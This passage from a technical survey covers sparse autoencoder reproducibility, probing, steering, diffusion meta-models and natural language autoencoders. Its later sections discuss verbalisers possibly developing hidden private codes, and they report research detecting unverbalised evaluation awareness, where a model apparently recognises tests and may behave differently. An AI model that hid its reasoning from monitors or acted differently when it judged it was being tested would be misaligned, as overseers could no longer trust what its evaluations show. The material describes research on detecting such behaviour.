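An experiment by Gerasimov and colleagues suggests that optimisation isn't the whole problem. They pooled latents from many runs, selected those most likely to reappear and used them to initialise a new SAE. After brief training, this SAE explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one. The loss therefore barely distinguishes a stable dictionary from a less stable one. Further training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions.

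Splitting can also make runs look more different than they are. Suppose one run splits the feature "words starting with L" by capitalisation and another by word length. If each run splits the feature in half and the two splits are unrelated, every piece in one run has an activation similarity of only 0.5 with each piece in the other. The pieces add up to the same feature in both runs, so this difference doesn't matter to anyone who examines the pieces together.

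### Whether more data helps

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) prove in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* that, as a dataset grows, an SAE trained on a random fraction of it eventually matches one trained on all of it. The proof assumes that training approaches the best solution and that this solution is unique apart from the order of the latents, and more data can't compensate if either assumption fails.

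In their experiments, more data improved agreement. They compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million, using the same matching rule as Paulo and Belrose. For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, the share of matched latents rose from 2% to 17% and then 29%. For ReLU SAEs, it rose from 28% to 41% and then 47%. Reconstruction quality approached the reference SAE's much earlier, so good reconstruction didn't reliably show that the latents had stabilized.

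These figures may overstate how well independent runs would agree. In two of the three matched pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe, the latent has the same index in both SAEs. With at least 16,384 latents, this would be very unlikely unless the SAEs had started from the same weights. The number of training steps is also unclear. Ghosh and colleagues write that they kept it fixed, but also that they used each activation only once. With batches of 2,048, 5 million activations are enough for about 2,400 steps and 500 million for about 244,000, so some of the improvement may come from longer training.

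Gerasimov and colleagues trained on far more data, up to 10 billion tokens. The share of unstable latents fell at first but levelled off at about 8%.

### When two latents count as the same

All these results depend on how researchers match latents. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, compare three measures:

- Decoder similarity compares the directions that two latents add to the reconstruction.
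- Activation similarity compares when they fire and how strongly.
- Causal similarity compares how the model's output changes when each latent is removed.

The first two can disagree completely. Two latents with identical decoder directions may never fire on the same input, and two that always fire together may have perpendicular directions. If the rest of the network is linear, with matrix $J$, the causal similarity of latents $j$ and $k$ is

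$$\rho_{jk}\,\cos(Jd_j,\,Jd_k),$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is their activation similarity. Consider a network that adds the second and third numbers of an activation and ignores the first. Latents with directions (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) have a decoder similarity of zero, but both raise the output by the same amount. If they always fire together in the same proportions, their activation and causal similarities are both 1.

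One-to-one matching also treats two latents as either matched or unmatched, even when they correspond only partly. Suvorikova and colleagues instead divide each latent's share of the dictionary's total squared activation among latents in the other SAE. The method favours latents that fire together and requires every share to be used exactly once. In a small model trained on children's stories, it assigned 99% of one latent's share to a latent in another run, and both responded to words such as "mom" and "dad". But this was only 55% of the second latent's share, so calling them the same feature would hide a large difference.

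The weighting matters because weak latents account for much of the disagreement between runs. Across six combinations of model and SAE width, the latents with the lowest activation together contributed 10% of total squared activation but 28–40% of the measured difference. Researchers searching for rare behaviours can't discount these latents, though those who care mainly about reconstruction might reasonably do so.

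### Whether SAEs find canonical units

Some researchers hoped that a large enough SAE would find a definitive list of features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues call such a list canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no feature on it divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness by moving latents between SAEs of different sizes, and atomicity by decomposing the latents.

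The first test compared two SAEs trained on GPT-2, one with 768 latents and one with 1,536. In the larger SAE, 657 latents had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with every latent in the smaller one. Adding such latents to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, so they supplied something it lacked. Adding latents with a closer match usually increased the error, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. Using these latents to replace their counterparts in the smaller SAE, instead of adding them, reduced the error on average.

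Size more likely explains most of the 657 unmatched latents, though different seeds might also have produced some. Paulo and Belrose report that earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 found more than 90% agreement between seeds.

To test whether SAE latents are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of the first. This meta-SAE had 2,304 latents and reconstructed each of the 49,152 directions from about four of its latents. The direction for Albert Einstein, for instance, decomposed into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given explanations of the parts, GPT-4o-mini identified the matching original latent from five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

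This shows that many latents contain directions for more general concepts, which is what a sparsity penalty encourages. The latents may still be more than combinations of those concepts, because the meta-SAE left 45% of the variance in their directions unexplained, and that remainder could include a component specific to Einstein. The network might also have a single Einstein feature whose direction happens to lie close to those of related concepts, and the meta-SAE would decompose that too.

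Leask and colleagues conclude that no single width gives a unique and complete set of atomic features, and recommend trying several widths for each task. Their evidence comes from two fairly small language models and does not rule out the existence of canonical features.

### How runs can agree on the wrong features

Agreement between runs is useful evidence only if the runs would not make the same mistake. In the music and jazz example, the sparsity penalty favours a jazz latent whose direction also contains music. Every run that minimises the loss will learn this direction, so these runs will agree on the wrong feature.

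ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty may be so reproducible partly because strong constraints reduce the number of solutions, whether or not the remaining ones are correct. On the artificial data of Barin-Pacela and colleagues, TopK SAEs learned much more accurate directions than ReLU SAEs, although TopK SAEs are less reproducible on GPT-2. This comparison isn't decisive, because the ReLU SAEs on the artificial data had an unusually weak penalty.

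SAEs can also agree because they started from the same weights. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in its Gemma Scope collection had the same seed. The shared seed may partly explain why one study could match latents between adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

### SAEs trained on random networks

Randomising the network tests whether a score depends on anything the network learned. Automated explanation scores can fail this test. Heap, Lawson, Farnik and Aitchison found that trained and random transformers had similar average scores in several settings. Their paper first appeared in 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, and a later version has the more cautious title *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*.

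This comparison keeps the architecture, the text and the SAE training method, and replaces only the learned weights. A random transformer still gives different tokens different vectors, so an SAE can learn a latent for one token or a few related ones. A short explanation can accurately predict the activations of such a latent. The latent reflects real structure in the text, but the network didn't learn to compute it.

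A high explanation score is therefore not enough to show that a latent reflects something the network learned. SAEs may still find different latents in trained and random networks, since very different latents can have the same average score.

Agreement between seeds distinguished a trained network from a random one. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their experiment on a randomly initialised GPT-2, the share of stable latents fell sharply, though explanation scores could remain high. Training therefore gives activations a structure that leads SAEs with different seeds to learn more similar dictionaries, but later layers may not use the resulting latents.

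### SAEs with random parts

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained network but randomised parts of the SAE. For their main experiments, they trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, using 500 million tokens.

| Version | What is random | What training can change | Claim it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen decoder | Dictionary directions | Encoder | A good score requires learned directions |
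| Soft-frozen decoder | Starting directions | Encoder, and directions within a limit | A good score requires directions that move far from their random starts |
| Frozen encoder | Encoder directions | Thresholds and decoder | A good score requires the SAE to learn what each latent responds to |

In the soft-frozen version, every dictionary direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The next table compares the versions on four tests. Explanation accuracy is the share of passages for which GPT-4o-mini correctly judged whether a latent would fire. The probing test classifies text using one latent. The editing test changes one fact about a subject, such as the country a city is in, and checks whether other facts stay the same.

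| Test | Fully trained | Soft-frozen decoder | Frozen decoder | Frozen encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FVE (JumpReLU, L0 of 160) | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Explanation accuracy (BatchTopK, L0 of 160) | 0.90 | 0.88 | – | above 0.7 for about 30% of latents |
| Probing accuracy (BatchTopK, L0 of 225) | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Editing score (BatchTopK, L0 of 160 or more) | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 at L0 of 160 |

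The probing result is the most damaging, because an SAE with completely random dictionary directions did as well as a trained one. The test uses labels to choose the best latent, and with tens of thousands to choose from, some will correlate with almost any concept. The editing test also uses supervision, to learn which latents to transfer from one subject to another. But trained SAEs were clearly better than both fully frozen versions at editing and reconstruction.

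Only the soft-frozen version came close to trained SAEs on those two tests, and its directions aren't really random. The cosine limit of 0.8 lets training turn each direction by up to 37 degrees. In Gemma-2-2B's 2,304 dimensions, the closest of 73,728 random directions to any given feature is typically about 85 degrees away. Training can therefore bring that direction within 48 degrees of the feature, a cosine of 0.67. Studies that compare seeds count two directions as a match at a cosine only slightly higher.

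Korznikov and colleagues added this version because they noticed that SAE directions stayed near their starting values after the loss levelled off. This would also exaggerate disagreement between seeds. If a direction keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its start, the part it gains from training has length 0.6. Two latents from different random starts could gain the same part and still have a cosine of only about 0.36. Not every latent can stay this close to its start, since Gerasimov and colleagues found that about half had a match above 0.7 in nearly every run.

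### What benchmarks measure

SAEBench (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) combines many of the usual tests. It measures reconstruction, explanation quality, absorption and how well a single latent identifies a concept. The remaining tests edit or remove latents and measure whether this removes a misleading correlation, affects one class without affecting others, changes one fact about a subject, or removes the model's knowledge of a topic while preserving its other knowledge.

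These tests cover more of what researchers want from an SAE than reconstruction does, but they don't reliably show whether its latents are reproducible. Ghosh and colleagues ran SAEBench on their SAEs and found that many scores were similar after 5 million and 500 million tokens. For one ReLU SAE, explanation quality was 0.703 after 5 million tokens and 0.712 after 500 million. Accuracy with a single latent rose from 0.756 to 0.805, while the score for editing facts fell from 0.657 to 0.641. Chanin compared the tests with recovery of known features and found that some also depend heavily on their settings.

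### Detecting known concepts

In sparse probing, a researcher chooses a few latents and trains a classifier on their values. The fair comparison is with an ordinary probe on the original activations, because the SAE code can't contain information about the text that the activation lacks. The SAE could still help by putting this information in a form that lets a classifier learn from fewer labelled examples or makes it less sensitive to errors in them.

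In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE probes outperform standard methods when data is scarce, classes are unbalanced, labels are incorrect, or training and test data differ. SAE probes did better on some data sets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods didn't consistently improve results.

The apparent advantage of SAEs over probes can depend on which tokens each method uses. Suppose a text mentions a disease in its first sentence. A classifier that combines SAE latents from every token can detect it there, while a probe on the last token can use only the information that attention has carried forward to that token. According to Lamsiyah and colleagues, the apparent advantage of such SAE classifiers shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues compared them with probes that also combined information from all tokens.

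Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar conclusion in 2025. Smith and colleagues tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the training data. SAE probes did worse than simple linear probes. The team then gave SAE research a lower priority, although it didn't conclude that SAEs were useless. One detection task isn't enough to judge their value, and ordinary probes have the greatest advantage when there are labelled examples of a known concept.

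### Changing a model's behaviour

Testing whether the model uses a latent requires an edit. The simplest method changes the code from $a$ to $a'$ and replaces the activation with its new reconstruction. But this also discards everything the SAE failed to reconstruct, so the output can change even if $a' = a$. Lamsiyah and colleagues recommend adding only the difference to the original activation:

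$$x' = x + D(a' - a).$$

This separates the effect of the edit from that of reconstruction error. The edited activation may still be one the model would never produce, and a change in the output doesn't show that the model normally computes its output in the same way.

In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) applied edits of this form to Gemma 3 models with 1 and 4 billion parameters. They looked for latents that predicted wrong answers on eight sets of multiple-choice questions, and excluded many that mainly tracked the prompt's format, the order or letters of the answers, or the topic. They then switched off each remaining latent, set it to its average or increased it, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer over the best wrong one.

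Latents that the researchers selected from the question or the answer options shifted this preference more than random active latents did. They also corrected more wrong answers, though still few. An edit that helped with one prompt could hurt when the wording or the order of answers changed. The latents therefore somewhat influenced the model's choice, but Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that they hadn't found the mechanism behind its errors.

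They also tested latents chosen by an earlier method, HalluSAE, and found that 95.5% failed their check for format and content effects. The check ranks every latent on four measures and rejects those above the 80th percentile on any of them. If the four measures were independent, 59% of latents would fail even if format and content affected none of them unusually. The HalluSAE figure is well above 59%, but it should not be compared with zero.

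SAEs can also be worse than simpler methods at controlling a model. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a test in which the goal was to make a model answer in a chosen language. Adding the average difference between activations for different languages scored 84.5, while doing the same with SAE latents scored 42.3. The two methods edited different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

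### Discovering unknown concepts

One reply to these results is that detection and control are the wrong uses for SAEs. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts* (Peng, Movva, Pierson and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. SAEs have an advantage in discovering unknown concepts because they need no labels.

Movva, Peng and colleagues had put this into practice earlier in 2025, in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. They trained SAEs on vectors that represent whole texts and selected latents that predicted an outcome, such as which headline attracts more readers. They then had a language model describe each latent in words and tested the descriptions on new texts. They reported that this produced more hypotheses that held up than methods that ask a language model to propose hypotheses directly. *BehaviorBox* (2025) uses a similar approach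 to compare language models. It trains an SAE on vectors that combine a word's representation in context with the probabilities the models assign to that word, to find specific kinds of text on which one model does better.

Seed dependence matters less when SAEs are used to generate hypotheses. If a latent leads to the hypothesis that questions in headlines attract readers, researchers can test that hypothesis on headlines without knowing whether a second SAE would contain the same latent. Training several SAEs may even help, because each can lead to hypotheses that the others don't.

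Independent tests are needed more, however. If none of 16,384 latents were related to an outcome, about 800 would still appear to be at the usual 5% significance level. A convincing explanation doesn't remove this problem, since even SAEs trained on random networks can have latents with high explanation scores.

Successful discovery can show that a pattern exists in the text or in the model's behaviour, but not that the network represents the pattern as a separate feature, which is the conclusion interpretability researchers often want. It also can't show that the list of features is complete. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that listing all of a model's features could establish that the model will never lie. Their results count against relying on one SAE for this, because another seed would produce different latents.

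Assessments from 2026 set different standards of evidence for different uses. For a claim about what a latent means, Lamsiyah and colleagues want its description to distinguish it from similar latents on difficult examples. For a claim about the network's mechanism, they also want controlled edits and tests of other routes to the same output. Ghosh and colleagues recommend checking reproducibility for any claim about an individual latent. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a rejection of the method, and suggest requiring new types of SAE to outperform versions with random parts.

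## Generative models and written descriptions of activations

Two newer methods drop sparse autoencoders' assumption that an activation is the sum of a few fixed directions. In the first, a diffusion model learns the distribution of a network's activations, and researchers then search the diffusion model's internal units for features. The second, a natural language autoencoder (NLA), replaces the sparse code with a written description. Each method relies on its own approximations, and those behind NLAs closely resemble ones used in sparse coding.

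### How a diffusion model learns the distribution of activations

A diffusion model is a network that learns to remove noise from data. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained several, each on a billion activations from the middle layer of a Llama language model with about 1 or 8 billion parameters. They call each one a meta-model because it models another model's internal states.

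Each training step takes a standardised activation $z_0$, draws Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ and mixes the two:

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z_0 + t\,\varepsilon,$$

where $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives $z_t$ and $t$, and learns to predict $\varepsilon - z_0$, the direction from the activation to the noise. To generate a new activation, it starts from pure noise at $t=1$ and takes small steps against the predicted direction until $t$ reaches 0.

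The steps have to be small because the best prediction is an average over every activation that could have produced $z_t$. Suppose an activation is a single number, either 1 or −1 with equal probability. At $t=½$, a noisy value of 0.3 has a 77% chance of having come from 1, so the average is 0.54. One large step would end there, at a value that never occurs. With many small steps, the prediction becomes more certain along the way and the process ends at 1. On the larger Llama model, generated activations began to resemble real ones after about 20 steps.

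Luo and colleagues compared generated activations with real ones using the Fréchet distance, which depends only on the means and covariances of the two samples. For the smaller Llama model, their best meta-model scored 0.53, compared with 1.99 for SAE reconstructions and 0.22 for two samples of real activations. For the larger one, the scores were 5.93, 6.91 and 2.60. This is a weak test of whether a model has learned the network's features, because a single Gaussian with the right mean and covariance would score as well as real activations despite having no sparse structure.

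They also mixed real activations with noise at $t=½$, removed the noise with the meta-model and put the results back into the larger Llama model. This raised the language model's loss by 0.05, compared with 0.20 for an SAE. But the two methods pass on different amounts of information. The noisy mixture can carry up to half a bit per entry, or 2,048 bits in total. If 50 of the SAE's 131,072 latents are active, identifying them takes about 640 bits, plus the bits needed to record their strengths.

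The meta-model is also useful for steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its activations. Strong steering can produce activations unlike any the network normally computes and make the model's text repetitive. Luo and colleagues added noise to steered activations and removed it with the meta-model. This made steering more effective at the same fluency, for SAE directions and for two other kinds of steering vector. Some failures of SAE steering may therefore come from unnatural activations, even when the direction is right.

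### Features in the units of a diffusion model

A diffusion model has no dictionary, so Luo and colleagues looked for features in its hidden units, which they call meta-neurons. For each of 113 yes/no classification tasks, they used labelled examples to find the single best unit. The table gives the average area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the unit | Llama, 1 billion | Llama, 8 billion |
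|---|---|---|
| SAE latents | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Entries of the activation | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| MLP neurons | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| Meta-neurons | 0.84 | 0.87 |

The meta-model offers more units to choose from than the activation does, about 98,000 compared with 4,096 for the larger Llama. But the SAE offers even more and did worse, so the number of units can't fully explain the meta-model's scores. Meta-models trained with more compute also scored higher, which suggests that the scores depend on what the meta-model learned.

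The loss followed a power law in compute, and its distance from the estimated minimum halved with every 60-fold increase. This makes further reductions in the loss predictable, but the loss doesn't reward a unit for representing a single concept. Success on 113 chosen tasks is weak evidence of what the other units represent. Meta-neurons also don't add up to the activation as a dictionary's directions do, so a researcher can't use them to list an activation's contents. Luo and colleagues treat each token's activation separately, as standard SAEs do, and mention this as a limitation.

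### Learning to describe activations from labelled examples

Meta-neurons and SAE latents both need someone to name them. Another approach is to train a language model to describe activations directly. *LatentQA* introduced a task in which a model answers open-ended questions about activations, after training on activations paired with questions and answers.

Later versions are called activation oracles. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes an oracle that is a fine-tuned copy of the model under study. It receives a question and one activation per token of the original text, inserted at placeholder positions in its prompt. A wrong answer doesn't show that the activations lack the information, because the oracle may be unable to put it into words.

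An oracle's correct answer can also mislead, because the oracle may recover the original text from the activations and answer from that text. Researchers call this problem text inversion. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) lists it alongside invented details and vague answers. The paper's four changes to the training and inputs made oracles more convenient to use but only marginally more capable.

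The main limitation is that researchers can train an oracle only on facts they already know about the activations. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to explain SAE latents from their decoder directions, using existing automated explanations as labels. For their largest model at an early layer, 52–81% of the new explanations agreed with the existing ones, depending on the test set. For their smallest model at a late layer, only 6–10% agreed, with the same amount of training data. Even a model that agreed perfectly with the existing explanations would reproduce any mistakes in them, and Meng and colleagues caution that those explanations aren't established ground truth.

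### How a natural language autoencoder works

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the labels with a reconstruction test. Their method, which Anthropic published in May 2026, uses two networks made from copies of the model under study:

- The **verbaliser** receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description. The activation, multiplied by a constant, takes the place of one token's embedding. The verbaliser then writes a few short passages, with a limit of about 500 tokens.
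- The **reconstructor** keeps only the layers up to the one that produced the activation. It reads the description, and a learned affine map turns its internal state at the last token into a predicted activation.

With $h$ for an activation scaled to length 1 and $z$ for its description, the loss is

$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E_h\,\mathbb E_{z\sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot\mid h)}\big[\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2\big],$$

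where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. Training has two stages. The first is a warm start, because a plain copy of a language model has never received an activation as input and writes nonsense. Claude Opus 4.5 reads text that stops at a random point and writes down the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. The verbaliser learns to write this summary from the activation at the last token, and the reconstructor learns to predict the activation from the summary. The FVE after this stage is typically 0.3–0.4.

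The second stage repeats three steps:

1. The verbaliser writes descriptions of a batch of activations. In the open-model versions, it writes several for each activation.
2. Reinforcement learning makes descriptions with a smaller reconstruction error more likely. Ordinary gradients can't do this, because they don't pass through a choice of words. A Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty limits how far the verbaliser moves from its warm-started version.
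3. The reconstructor takes one step of ordinary regression, using the descriptions as inputs and the original activations as targets.

The FVE rises roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. It reached 0.6–0.8 in the NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated. For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors and raised the FVE from 0.38 to 0.71.

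Chalnev independently developed a very similar method in 2026, called cycle-consistent activation oracles, which also combines a supervised warm start with reinforcement learning and a KL penalty. According to *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), its descriptions identified the right activation among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. Chalnev took this mainly as confirmation that the cycle works, not that the descriptions are good. Linear probes classified the same activations better. Picking one candidate out of 1,000 takes only about 10 bits of information, so a long description can succeed with a few correct hints and many false statements.

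### Why reconstruction doesn't fix the meaning of the words

The loss compares only the two activations, not the text between them. If the verbaliser swapped the words "French" and "German" in its descriptions, and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would stay the same but the text would mislead readers. The same holds for any one-to-one exchange of descriptions. In an NLA, the warm start and the KL penalty select between solutions that fit equally well, as sparsity helps to do in dictionary learning.

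Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the loss doesn't require readable text. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the FVE went up. To look for hidden codes in the finished NLAs, they paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. These changes lowered the FVE only slightly, so the reconstructor depends little on exact wording. This is good evidence against a code hidden in punctuation or word order, but weaker evidence that the statements are true, because paraphrasing, shuffling and translation largely preserve meaning, including any false claims.

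Rewriting the descriptions to remove contradictions reduced the FVE substantially. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues expected this because the rewriting removes information. The drop also suggests that contradictory statements can help the reconstructor. For example, suppose an activation points halfway between the directions for two perpendicular concepts, and the reconstructor averages the directions of the concepts the text mentions. The squared error is 0.59 if the text names one concept and zero if it names both. The verbaliser would therefore earn the highest reward by mentioning both, even if the original text contained neither.

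*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) judges faithfulness by checking whether each claim in a description is true of the activation and grounded in it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) raises a related concern about the reconstructor. The reconstructor reads the description inside a fixed prompt, so a learned map has to convert its internal state into the one the original text produced. An accurate conversion doesn't show which statements in the description the map relied on.

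### How each approximation can bias the descriptions

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't present NLAs as approximate Bayesian inference, but the training objective has that form. If the reconstructor is fixed and the KL penalty has weight $\beta$, the best possible verbaliser is

$$\mathrm{AV}^*(z\mid h)\ \propto\ \mathrm{AV}_0(z\mid h)\;\exp\!\big(-\|h-\mathrm{AR}(z)\|_2^2/\beta\big),$$

where $\mathrm{AV}_0$ is the warm-started verbaliser. This has the structure of Bayes' rule. The warm-started verbaliser acts as the prior, and the exponential acts as the likelihood of the activation under Gaussian noise. (In practice, they also applied a logarithm to the reward, which changes the weighting but not the general argument.) The biases below follow from this reading and are mostly inferences, not results from their experiments.

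**The warm start** determines which descriptions are more likely when they reconstruct the activation equally well. Suppose one description mentions Korean royal history and another adds the name of a king who isn't in the text. If the name doesn't affect the reconstruction and the warm-started verbaliser is three times as likely to include it as to leave it out, the best verbaliser will be too. The summaries also mix facts with plausible guesses, because the prompt asked Claude to imagine what a language model would be "thinking about". The NLA can learn to guess in the same way, as well as learning the format. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues confirm that the format persisted through training and expect the summaries to introduce unknown biases.

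A study by Zhang and Turner supports this concern. It found that NLAs with different initialisations reached similar reconstruction accuracy but differed in how plausible their explanations were, according to *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026).

The KL penalty favours text that the warm-started verbaliser would have written, which is usually fluent. If an activation contains something hard to express in ordinary English, an accurate but strange description incurs a higher penalty than a smooth but incomplete one. Reducing the penalty would allow more unusual descriptions, but would also make it easier for the verbaliser to use a private code.

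The verbaliser is an amortised encoder, like the encoder of an SAE, so it can miss the best description of an individual activation. One could estimate how much worse its typical description is by sampling 100 descriptions of the same activation and comparing the best reconstruction with the average. A large difference would show that some descriptions reconstruct the activation much better than those the verbaliser normally writes, but they would not necessarily be more truthful.

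The reconstructor can fill in details missing from the description. If nearly all text about baseball in the training data is in English, a description that mentions only baseball may be enough to reconstruct both the baseball feature and the English feature. The reader would then learn only about baseball. The reconstructor can also ignore details. A feature that accounts for 0.5% of the variance raises the FVE by at most 0.005, so training does little to make its description correct, however much the feature matters to a safety researcher.

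An informal experiment fits the idea that the reconstructor fills in details missing from the text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lin and Chanin (2026) gave a reconstructor the written labels of SAE latents. The activations it returned almost always had a very low cosine similarity with the latents' directions. A reconstructor produces a whole activation, and if an activation contains 50 perpendicular features of equal strength, its cosine similarity with any one of them is only about 0.14. Lin and Chanin also passed latents' directions to the verbaliser, which sometimes wrote reasonable explanations, but they don't know why this works.

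### Informative descriptions with invented details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether descriptions became more informative as the FVE rose. They chose five settings where they could anticipate what an activation contained, then checked whether another model could recover this information from the description. Scores improved during training for NLAs on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6, though sometimes only slightly. The Opus 4.6 NLA's score on text classification rose from 83% to 86%, so most of its ability on this test came from the warm start.

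The descriptions also contain confabulations, which are false statements about the original text. In Lek and colleagues' example, the text gives a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description correctly mentions that someone's real name follows, but the names it gives are "Kristopher Ellis", "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell". Two of these surnames end in "ell", like the real one, so they may help the reconstructor by preserving part of the correct spelling.

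Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that statements about the general theme were more often correct than those about specific details. Statements that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true, so they recommend reading for repeated themes. However, the same verbaliser produced all the descriptions and can repeat a mistake across them, so agreement between descriptions isn't independent confirmation.

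Deleting true statements one at a time harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual statements. Deleting false statements related to the topic did more harm than deleting unrelated false ones, as one would expect if the reconstructor uses an invented king's name as a sign that the text is about Korean history.

Studies disagree about whether training makes confabulation worse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the rate stayed roughly flat. Lek and colleagues repeated the method on three open models and found that both unsupported statements and writing defects increased with FVE. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at 0.78 to 0.96. This doesn't show that better reconstruction causes confabulation, because almost any two quantities that rise during training will be correlated.

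The table compares Anthropic's released NLAs with the new ones for the two models that both groups used. "Continuation" is how often another model could use the description to pick the true next 32 tokens from ten options.

| NLA | Classification | Continuation | Unsupported statements | Share of text affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, released | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, repeated | 79.7% | 97.6% | 83.7% | 68.3% |
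| Gemma-3-12B, released | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% | 67.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B, repeated | 84.2% | 96.2% | 77.8% | 44.2% |

The two Gemma NLAs are almost equally informative, but unsupported statements make up a much smaller share of one's text than the other's, so much of the confabulation is unnecessary for these tasks. The percentages also overstate how often the descriptions are wrong about the activation, because a statement counts as unsupported unless the preceding text states or implies it. A correct statement about which word the model is about to write could therefore count as unsupported, and the warm start encourages such statements.

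Lek and colleagues also checked that the descriptions conveyed more than the topic. They compared each description with that of a closely related text that had a different answer, such as "Alice lent Bob a book" and "Bob lent Alice a book". At the warm start, the correct description made the right answer about 2 to 3 times as probable as the mismatched one did. Within a few hundred training steps, the ratio rose to between 3 and 11.

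### Rewarding more than one reconstruction

Lek and colleagues identify another weakness of the loss, which would remain with a perfect reconstructor. Many activations can fit the same description, but the reconstructor has to return one. If $\mu(z)$ is the average of the activations that fit description $z$, the lowest possible expected error for a prediction of length 1 is

$$2 - 2\|\mu(z)\|_2.$$

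The reward therefore depends only on this average. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. Describing it as horizontal rules out half the possibilities, but the average of left and right is zero, as is the average of all four. The best expected error is 2 in both cases, so the verbaliser gets no reward for this correct and useful information.

Their alternative, Flow-NLA, replaces the reconstructor with a diffusion model that receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation. For example, if the noisy copy lies between up and right, the word "horizontal" rules out up and improves the prediction. Across three models, Lek and colleagues report that Flow-NLA kept substantial gains in informativeness, limited the growth of confabulation and produced fewer writing defects than ordinary NLAs. As they acknowledge, the new loss still rewards predicting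 the activation rather than making true statements. Swapping words consistently would leave this loss unchanged too.

### Editing a description to change the output

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the network uses what a description mentions by giving Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model normally ends the second line with "rabbit". The NLA's description mentioned a rabbit at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

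The researchers changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited versions into activations, and the researchers added the difference between the two to the model's activation at the line break. Errors common to both reconstructions cancel out in the difference. When they added it with enough strength, "rabbit" disappeared and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some of the resulting lines were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change Opus 4.6's rhyme, but it consistently changed Haiku 3.5's when the NLA was at a layer known to be involved in planning.

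The rhyme experiment doesn't prove that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit", because adding a direction for "mouse" might make that word more likely in any context. In a second experiment that addressed this problem, the system prompt promised a reward for even numbers while the user asked for an odd one, and Opus 4.6 usually gave an even number. Replacing "reward" with "penalty" in the description increased odd answers more than a random direction did. Since the edit didn't mention the new answer, the result is better evidence that the description captured something that influences the choice. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

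### Evaluation awareness

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it as a test and behaves differently. Researchers usually detect this evaluation awareness when the model mentions it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for it in responses that don't mention it. They used the NLAs to describe activations from 50 random tokens in each response by Opus 4.6, and counted the response as showing awareness if a grader found it in any of the descriptions.

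Anthropic's summary of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that this measure was positive in 16% of responses to a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned being tested. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for real conversations on claude.ai. The measure flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations.

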